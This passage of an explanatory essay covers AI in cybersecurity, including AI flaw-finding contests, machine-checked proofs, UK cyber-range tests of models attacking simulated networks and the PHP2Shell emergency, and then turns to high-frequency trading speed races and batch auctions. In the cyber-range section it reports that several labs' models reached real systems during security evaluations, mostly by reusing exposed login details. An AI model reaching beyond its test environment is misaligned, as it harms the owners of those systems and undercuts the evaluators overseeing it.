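DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task, but a task is any scored success, such as demonstrating or patching a flaw, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, including patches. A developer running one system instead of seven would pay less but would probably miss some flaws. Even $5,000 is well within the range of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

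After the final, DARPA offered the seven finalists a further $1.4 million to work on important software already in use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in it, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But the teams in the challenge all did the same defensive work and faced no attackers, so the results show how cheaply AI can find and fix flaws, but not whether the fixes would keep out a determined attacker.

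### Proving that a flaw is absent

Searching for flaws can never show that none are left, but a formal proof can do so for a particular kind of flaw. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on many test inputs to try to make them crash. The 180 million lines average about 1.5 million per library.

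The researchers started from existing tests, which show that a library survives the inputs somebody has tried. The corresponding proofs show that no input up to a set size can cause a memory error, a common mistake that can let an attacker take control of a program. Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some of them to complete the proofs. Such proofs used to take far too long for most projects. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

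Hillis's sorting networks had the same advantage, since a researcher could check them on every list that mattered. Once a proof rules out a kind of attack, attackers gain nothing by getting better at it, so competition over that kind of attack ends. But the proofs cover only single-threaded test programs compiled for one family of chips, and they don't protect against stolen passwords, badly configured servers or flaws elsewhere in the system.

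### Attacks on simulated networks

AI models have also quickly become better at attacking networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

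The institute had spent five months building that range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network also had no active defenders, and a real company with people watching its network might have held out longer. In an earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored almost the same on evasion, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also could not break into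 fully hardened targets.

Both tests measured finished models, so they show that the ability rose but not how much of the rise came from contests with defenders and how much from general improvement at programming and planning. Only the part that came from contests would count as escalation.

Testing such models is risky because they can reach real systems, unlike Core War programs, which are confined to their simulator. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

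### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, attackers and defenders worked at the same time on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. The flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one vulnerability back to 2024, when a developer fixing a different problem noticed the first signs of it. The security team could imagine an attack but found no way to carry one out, and every fix they considered had serious drawbacks, such as breaking other software. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

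AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a way to carry out the attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. Since several teams found the flaw within two weeks, a capable attacker could probably have found it too. The foundation made the fix its top priority but still took 71 days to release it.

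Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working shortly before the release, and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation also accuses the software company Chainguard of distributing the fix early, which would have let attackers work out the flaw from the fix before most users had it. Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

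At least one outsider seems to have known about the flaw even earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the public announcement. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

The first confirmed successes were also against a decoy, and in late October SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Reports of attacks on real systems followed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign, uncovered by the security firm Dream, in which an attacker broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two of them appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

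The attacker started from a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240, and breached about one in ten of those. Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group and found traces of several AI tools, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The US government's cybersecurity agency declined to comment on the report.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins does not settle the question. The lack of mass attacks may be because so many people patched or disconnected their servers in time, or because the attack was hard to adapt to ordinary websites. Dream's attacker had to build a version for one type of firewall, and many experts had expected most attacks to need such tailoring. Separating the two explanations would take a comparable flaw that nobody had been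 warned about.

The emergency also showed that releasing a patch does not make every system safe. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the patch. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive one.

### Who gains from cheap discovery

A fall in the cost of finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but a defender has to fix nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 20 of 63 planted flaws remained unpatched. An attacker who picked from the 63 at random would hit an unpatched flaw about a third of the time, and would have about an 85% chance of hitting at least one in five independent tries.

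Speed matters as much as cost, and writing the patch is often the quick part. The systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes, while PHP's maintainers took 71 days because they had to choose a repair that worked across a huge range of other software and then coordinate its release. Dream's attacker was inside real firewalls two or three days later. AI has also added to the maintainers' work. Between 1 July and the release, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

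Developers can improve defenders' chances by giving them strong models first. PHP's maintainers had access to Claude Mythos and to an OpenAI tool for checking reported attacks. For everyone else, OpenAI restricts what its models will do. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on GPT-6 Astra when an account looks risky.

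Such a head start may be short. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent this kind of reuse.

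Defenders may have a lasting advantage because old software contains a limited number of flaws. A developer can search the source code before release, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Once a defender finds a flaw that an attacker has kept secret, the attacker can no longer use it on patched systems. Easier discovery should therefore use up the easy flaws, and proofs can stop some kinds from coming back.

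Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, who noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks on newly found flaws, but Horne expected one.

Martin summarises an argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Automated systems do well with a clear signal, and attackers have one because an attack either works or fails. Defenders rarely do, because an uneventful day may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a botched defence can cause the very disruption it was meant to prevent. For example, a patch might take down the VPN that staff use to reach the company's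 network, or a new firewall rule might break part of the business. Some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it.

Chismon's argument is stronger for the next few years because it describes the delays that held up PHP. The argument that the supply of flaws is limited is more convincing over a longer period, but only for software that somebody maintains and users update. New code will also bring new flaws. Most likely, well-maintained systems will become very hard to attack while neglected ones become easier. The attacks the NCSC has seen fit that pattern, since none used a new kind of weakness.

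### Speed races between traders

Some of the effort spent on security leaves users safer, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. In automated trading, the contest that economists call latency arbitrage produces almost no such lasting benefit. For example, a trading firm may be offering to sell a share for £10.00 when news makes it worth £10.01. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while rivals rush to buy at the old price. If a rival's message reaches the exchange first, the rival gains a penny at the firm's expense.

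*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) measured races between high-frequency traders on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. It counted a race when several traders tried to act on the same price at almost the same moment and at least one was too late. Ordinary market data include only successful orders, so the study used the messages that traders sent to the exchange, which also include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

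The shares of each of the largest British companies had about one race per minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). But firms that post offers expect to lose some races, and they cover those losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which other investors pay for. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at roughly half a basis point of trading volume, or half a penny on a £100 trade. Across the world's stock markets, that is about $5 billion a year. They also estimate that removing the races would cut the cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. The 17% figure relies on a model, because the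 exchange never ran without races.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), an earlier study by Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, shows the escalation. It followed two investments that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices drifted apart, a fast trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed.

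Companies spent heavily to keep up. One laid a cable between the two cities for about $300 million to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Each improvement raised the speed everyone else needed, so this is very close to the Red Queen's race. A firm with a faster connection is no safer when its rivals have one too, and outsiders bear part of the cost.

These races depend more on speed than on intelligence, so they are poor evidence about what a learning system would pick up from competition. They do show that escalation can continue for years without making either side more robust, as long as being slightly ahead is rewarded.

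### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed removing that reward through frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the matching trades at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

In the example, rivals who want the £10.00 share now have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.01 and leaves most of the penny with the seller. Being 10 millionths of a second faster helps only if the news breaks in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction. If auctions are a tenth of a second apart, that happens one time in 10,000. An exchange can impose such a rule because every order passes through it, but nobody has that kind of control over people who attack software.

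One objection is that fast automated traders have also helped to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices and to make prices reflect news quickly. Batch auctions would keep most of these benefits, because a tenth of a second is still very fast for an investor, but they would make some traders wait. Critics also doubt that a cost of half a penny per £100 justifies redesigning the market.

Getting exchanges to adopt auctions is the harder problem. If one exchange adopts them while others trade continuously, prices on the others will move between its auctions, and traders who want immediate certainty may go there instead. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data, and Budish and other economists have argued that this gives them little reason to end the speed races themselves. Taiwan's stock exchange used auctions, eventually held every five seconds, until it switched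 to continuous trading in 2020.
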